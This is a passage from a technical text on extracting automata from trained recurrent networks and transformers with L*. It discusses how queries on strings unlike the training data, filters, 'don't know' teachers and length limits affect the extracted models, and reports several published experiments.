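A misclassified string proves that the network has not learned the intended language, however poor the search that found it. If the search finds no such string and the final hypothesis is the intended automaton, one can conclude only that the network makes no mistake on the strings the teacher tried. The counting network would have passed as correct if its teacher had stopped a minute after L\* proposed the right automaton. Conformance tests have also refuted automata that both partition refinement and random sampling had accepted, and on dataset 6 of the TAYSIR competition a stronger test found many counterexamples to an automaton with almost no measured error.

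## What the answers mean on strings unlike the training data

Some of the strings that expose faults, such as `[S,,`, look unlike anything a user would type or a training set would contain. L\* finds them because it joins every prefix in its table to every suffix, regardless of what the network was trained on. The network can only answer yes or no, even for strings that make no sense, and L\* records these answers in the table like any others.

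### Where the strange strings come from

Take the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on email addresses. L\* starts with the empty string and the 38 single symbols, proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and receives the supplied address 0@m.com as a counterexample. It adds the address and its prefixes to $S$, which then has 8 strings, so the table has $8 \times 38 + 1 = 305$ rows. Suppose for the moment that the network classifies every string correctly and that an address may begin with a digit. The consistency repairs then add the suffixes m, om, com, .com, m.com and @m.com, one after another. Here are five of the rows and three of the seven columns, with the string that L\* has to ask about in each cell:

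| Prefix | Suffix `.com` | Suffix `m.com` | Suffix `@m.com` |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | `.com` | `m.com` | `@m.com` |
| `0` | `0.com` | `0m.com` | `0@m.com` (valid) |
| `0@m` | `0@m.com` (valid) | `0@mm.com` (valid) | `0@m@m.com` |
| `0@m.com` | `0@m.com.com` † | `0@m.comm.com` † | `0@m.com@m.com` † |
| `0@m.com@` | `0@m.com@.com` † | `0@m.com@m.com` † | `0@m.com@@m.com` † |

The daggers mark strings unlike anything in the training data, including the altered addresses among its invalid strings. `@m.com` does resemble the training data, because it is an address with one character missing. But to get `0@m.com@m.com` from `0@m.com`, the generator would have had to add six particular characters in the right order, and six random characters would match them about once in three billion tries. Of the table's 2,135 cells, only 222 hold valid addresses, and more than a hundred hold strings that contain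 `.com` twice.

L\* can't skip these cells, because it has to determine where every transition goes, including those from the state reached after a complete address.

Query learning ran into this problem long before anyone used a network as the teacher. In 1992 Baum and Lang tried a query algorithm on handwritten characters, with people answering the queries. According to *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012), the images the algorithm generated often had no structure and looked meaningless to people. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries*, names this disappointing result as one of the main reasons queries fell out of favour. A person can at least object to a meaningless query, whereas a network labels any string it is given.

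### Two readings of the answer

On the first reading, the network's answer on `0@m.com@m.com` is part of the function it computes, like its answer on any other string. Extraction is meant to recover the network's language, so the automaton should accept this string if the network does. The best argument for this reading is the faults described in the previous section. The test sets did not reveal the faults on `25.net` and `aca11` because they contained few or no similar strings, and an extraction confined to strings like those in the test sets would probably not have revealed them either.

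On the second reading, training never constrained the answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training strings, and the network's behavior on other strings is a by-product that might change if it were retrained from different random starting weights. If five networks trained this way on the same data disagree about a string, the data did not determine the answer. L\* still has to add states to represent such answers, and these states don't explain how the network handles the inputs it gets in use.

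The best argument for the second reading comes from a parallel debate about Shapley values, which score how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction. They are often computed by replacing some features with values from elsewhere and running the model on the result. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that these spliced inputs generally break the constraints that real data satisfy. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". The explanation for a picture of a real dog may then depend heavily on how the classifier treats black pixels. People can also exploit this dependence. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that relied solely on sensitive features, such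 as racial background, for all realistic inputs. After researchers changed the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs only, the Shapley values gave the sensitive features no weight.

L\* also splices inputs, since each cell of its table joins the beginning of one string to the end of another. A Shapley value averages over realistic and unrealistic inputs, so one kind can cancel out the other. But an L\* hypothesis matches each cell separately, so an odd answer in one cell can't change a sensible answer in another. Odd answers can still use up the time available for extraction. Someone who wanted to hide a network's rule from L\* could make the network behave erratically on strings with two @ signs, and the extraction might run out of time on those strings before it had learned much about ordinary email addresses.

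I would choose between the readings by asking who controls the inputs. The first reading is necessary if an adversary or a careless user can send any string, or if somebody wants to prove that the network never accepts a certain kind of string. The second suits someone who wants to explain how the network handles its usual inputs, or to replace it with a smaller model for those inputs. Usual inputs can include invalid strings. A bracket checker exists to reject unbalanced strings, so these are among its usual inputs even if its training set had few of them.

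### Fixing the answer in advance

The simplest way to avoid asking the network about implausible strings is to define a regular language $D$ of plausible ones, ask the network only about strings in $D$, and answer no for all others. L\* then learns the strings in $D$ that the network accepts, with no change to the algorithm. The artificial rejecting state of a thresholded language model filters strings similarly, but uses the model's own probabilities to determine which are implausible.

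A natural filter for the email network keeps only strings with exactly one @, which a three-state DFA can recognise. It would remove `0@m.com@m.com` and many similar strings, but also 25.net and the other two errors that the extraction found, since none of those three contains an @. The filter's correct rejections would have replaced the network's wrong answers, so the automaton would have looked more accurate than the network is.

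Fica and Otop help the learner by giving it rewriting rules. A rule such as "a letter between brackets can be deleted" lets the learner work out the answer for one string from the answer for another without asking. They intend the rules to be clearly true of the target, and warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning it. Nobody knows in advance whether such a rule is true of a network. The language model for three kinds of bracket accepts `[([a]])` and apparently goes wrong at the letter. A learner with the deletion rule would ask about `[([]])` instead and might never find the error.

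The same rules are still a good way to test a hypothesis, however. Fica and Otop prove that a minimal DFA satisfies a rule if and only if, from every state, both sides of the rule lead to the same state. A program can check this quickly, and if the check fails, it produces two strings that are equivalent under the rule but that the hypothesis classifies differently. If the rule is known to be true, one membership query shows which string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the experimenter can run the network on both strings. If the network also classifies them differently, it violates the rule; otherwise, one of them is a counterexample.

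### A bracket transformer with and without the filter

da Silva and Yovine measured what a fixed no can hide. Their learner builds tree automata, and the earlier method that they extend answers no for every tree that does not encode a well-matched string in the standard way. They distinguish two cases among these trees. Some are merely a second encoding of a well-matched string, so a no loses nothing. Others give an ill-matched string such as "(()", and here the network might have said yes. They first added a detector that puts each ill-matched string to the network and logs the answer but still tells the learner no. They then built a second learner that receives the network's real answer for these strings.

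| Target | Policy | States | Ill-matched queries | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket transformer | always no | 2 | 78 | 33 |
| Bracket transformer | ask the network | 53 | 12,001 | 9,535 |
| Program that accepts everything | always no | 2 | 684 | 684 |
| Program that accepts everything | ask the program | 21 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Balanced strings, also with one extra ")" in front | always no | 2 | 708 | 134 |
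| Balanced strings, also with one extra ")" in front | ask the program | 12 | 8,576 | 1,777 |

The two-state model of the transformer is exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. Anyone who saw only this model would think the transformer had learned its task perfectly, although the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 ill-matched queries. The program that accepts everything is an even clearer case. With the filter on, its model accepts all well-matched strings and nothing else, so the rule comes entirely from the filter.

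Each accepted ill-matched string is certain evidence, because no grammar of the kind the filtered learner produces could accept it. The counts are weaker evidence. Several trees can give the same string, and 9,535 out of 12,001 is not an error rate because the learner chooses the queries and follows up the acceptances it finds. The kinds of error are still informative. For the program that allows an extra ")" in front, every accepted string had too many closing brackets. The transformer's errors were more evenly divided, with 4,464 strings that had too many closing brackets and 5,071 that had too many opening brackets.

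I would not read much into the number 53 either. The program that accepts everything is very simple, yet its model has 21 states when the learner's queries include ill-matched strings. The extra states must come from the learner's rules, which still reject second encodings of well-matched strings. No finite automaton can tell those encodings apart from ill-matched strings in an arbitrary tree, because that requires counting brackets without limit. The size of the model therefore depends partly on when the sampling test stopped finding differences.

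On well-matched strings, the models from the two learners agreed on every sampled tree. For 15 targets that reject all ill-matched strings, 24,228 queries on such strings produced no acceptances, and the two learners gave identical results. So testing ill-matched strings takes extra queries but adds no states if the network rejects them all. That is a good reason to at least run the detector before trusting any filter.

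### Letting the teacher say "don't know"

The teacher can answer "don't know" for a string unlike the training data instead of rejecting it. The learner then only has to match the yes and no answers. The network itself never outputs "don't know", so the experimenter has to add a rule for when the teacher gives that answer, such as when the string falls outside a regular set of plausible strings or when retrained networks disagree about it.

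*Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers* (Grinchtein and Leucker, 2006) presents a learner for teachers that cannot always give a definite answer. It queries the teacher as L\* does, and if the table of answers still has gaps, it passes the table to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. If every query gets a definite answer, the method is as efficient as Angluin's.

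A small example, adapted from Stan and colleagues, shows what the solver has to do. Suppose that the teacher accepts 11, rejects 101 and doesn't know about anything else so far:

| String | In $S$? | ε | 1 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | ? | ? | ? |
| 0 | no | ? | ? | ? |
| 1 | no | ? | 1 | 0 |

With one state, all three rows would have to be the same. The first row would then need a 0 in column 01, and the second row a 1 in column 1. But both cells stand for the string 01 and must hold the same value, so the automaton needs another state. Several two-state automata fit the two answers, including one that accepts the strings of even length and one that accepts the strings without a 0.

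Later learners differ mainly in how they organise this search. Moeller, Wiener and colleagues (2023), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher*, fill the gaps with a similar solver and keep a queue of alternative tables. Stan and colleagues keep a single table, and their solver chooses which prefixes become states and fills the gaps in the same step. If the solver fails, it returns a small set of conditions that contradict each other, which identify the transitions that may need new states. If some suitable automaton has $n$ states, the learner finishes after at most $n-1$ such failures, although the number of prefixes can grow exponentially in the worst case.

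Gaps also interfere with the binary search on counterexamples, because the teacher may have no answer at the positions the search compares. Stan and colleagues instead look for any two positions with different definite answers. In one of their examples, a counterexample of six symbols gives the answers 0, ?, ?, 1, ?, 1, 1. The answer changes somewhere between the first position and the fourth, so the learner adds the three suffixes in that range. Finding such a range can take a number of queries proportional to the counterexample's length. For a string of 57 tokens, that could mean about 57 queries, while binary search needs about six.

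The teacher can also state facts of the form "if this string is accepted, so is that one" without knowing whether either string is accepted. For a network trained on bracket strings, an experimenter could state that adding a letter to an accepted string never causes it to be rejected, and use the network's answers for whatever that rule leaves undecided.

Stan and colleagues compared leaving "don't know" answers open with fixing them as yes or no, on models of systems with any number of communicating processes. Their learner, which leaves them open, solved 23 of 28 models, while L\* solved 17 when the teacher changed every "don't know" to no and 18 when it changed them to yes. Fixing the answers can hurt because the resulting language may not be regular, even if another way of filling the gaps gives a small automaton. On the models that every method solved, though, always answering yes was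 slightly faster, at 1.1 seconds against 1.4.

Leaving answers open makes learning take more computation. Deciding whether an automaton with $k$ states fits the definite answers is NP-hard, and *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* proves only an exponential bound on the number of queries its learner needs. The paper tested the learner on 1,900 problems made from random DFAs with 4 to 23 states. With a limit of 200 seconds per problem, the learner solved 1,805, compared with 1,073 for the learner of Moeller and colleagues, but it solved only 54 of the 95 problems made from 23-state DFAs. For most problems, the solver took over 95% of the running time. Learning automata with hundreds of states, which badly trained networks often produce, looks infeasible unless the open answers make them much smaller.

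The same paper describes an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the action sequences that crash the store has 20 states, most of which track things like logins. When either answer was allowed for sequences that cannot occur, the learner returned a concise automaton that describes only the bug.

Leaving answers open can also hide differences between networks. Another example in the paper asks for an automaton that accepts binary strings with an even number of each symbol and rejects strings of odd length, with no requirement for the others. The smallest solution has two states and accepts every string of even length. Two networks seem to have learned very nearly this rule, which is wrong, for the fifth Tomita grammar. If an experimenter had left open the strings with an odd number of each symbol, a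 network that had learned the grammar and one that accepted every even-length string would have produced the same automaton. Anyone who publishes such an automaton should therefore also publish the set of open strings.

### Counting only realistic strings

A third remedy leaves the membership queries unchanged but restricts the equivalence test to realistic strings. The counting network had a perfect test score, so an equivalence test that drew strings like those in the test set would almost certainly have accepted the correct automaton when L\* proposed it. The user would have had a compact and accurate description of the network's behaviour on realistic strings, but would not have learned that it accepts aca11.

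But even when the counterexamples are realistic, the table can fill with strings that aren't. The three-bracket model's automaton jumped in size after the counterexample `[([])]`, a balanced string like those in training. L\* exposed the network's irregularities when it combined pieces of this string with other prefixes and suffixes.

One might therefore restrict the membership queries to strings close to the training data. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* proposed such a rule for learning in general, allowing a query only if it differs from a training example in a few places, and Bary showed that even queries with a single change are more powerful than examples alone. But *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) proves that such queries cannot help to learn automata, even if they may change up to $n^{0.99}$ of a string's $n$ symbols. For $n = 100$ that would be 95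 symbols. The theorem concerns the limit of large $n$ and makes no assumption about the distribution of the examples, so a particular network may be much easier to learn. Still, much of L\*'s efficiency seems to come from querying strings unlike the training data.

### Strings longer than any in training

The most common unfamiliar strings are unusual only in their length. Weiss and colleagues trained most of their networks on strings of up to 100 symbols. A counterexample of 57 symbols can lead L\* to query strings longer than that, because each query joins a row's prefix to a column's suffix. The prefix may contain all 57 symbols plus one more, and the suffix may add about 50.

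Long strings often cause no problems. At 1,000 symbols, ten times the longest training length, many of the networks still behaved like a DFA with five or ten states. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes the "unexplored states hypothesis" to explain the failures, under which a recurrent model fails on long sequences if training covered only some of the hidden states it would reach by running indefinitely. In support, the paper reports that published Mamba-2 models could handle sequences of 32,000 tokens after just 100 more training steps, in which sequences started from hidden states the models can reach instead of the usual initial state.

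The hypothesis fits what extraction has found. A network that has learned a small regular language keeps returning to the same few clusters of vectors, even on long strings. But a network that counts may reach a new vector with every symbol, and its answers are unreliable beyond the largest count in training. This suggests a better rule for answering "don't know" than length alone. The experimenter could record the hidden vectors for the training strings and answer "don't know" whenever a new string leads to a vector far from all of them. This rule would need a cut-off for "far", and the "don't know" answers might hide the point at which the network stops counting correctly.

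If there has to be a limit on length, the teacher's answers beyond it greatly affect the extracted automaton. Suppose a network has learned the strings without 000 perfectly, but the experimenter trusts it only up to 100 symbols. If the teacher rejects every longer string, the automaton must track length as well as consecutive zeros, and the minimal DFA grows from 4 states to 298. If the teacher answers "don't know" for longer strings, four states are enough. Any four-state DFA that fits the remaining answers also accepts the correct language, because two four-state DFAs that accept different languages always disagree on some string of at most six symbols.

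For most uses, however, I would keep querying the network on long strings and record its answers unchanged. Users send longer inputs than the training set contained, and they can't tell from the string itself that the network wasn't trained on any that long.
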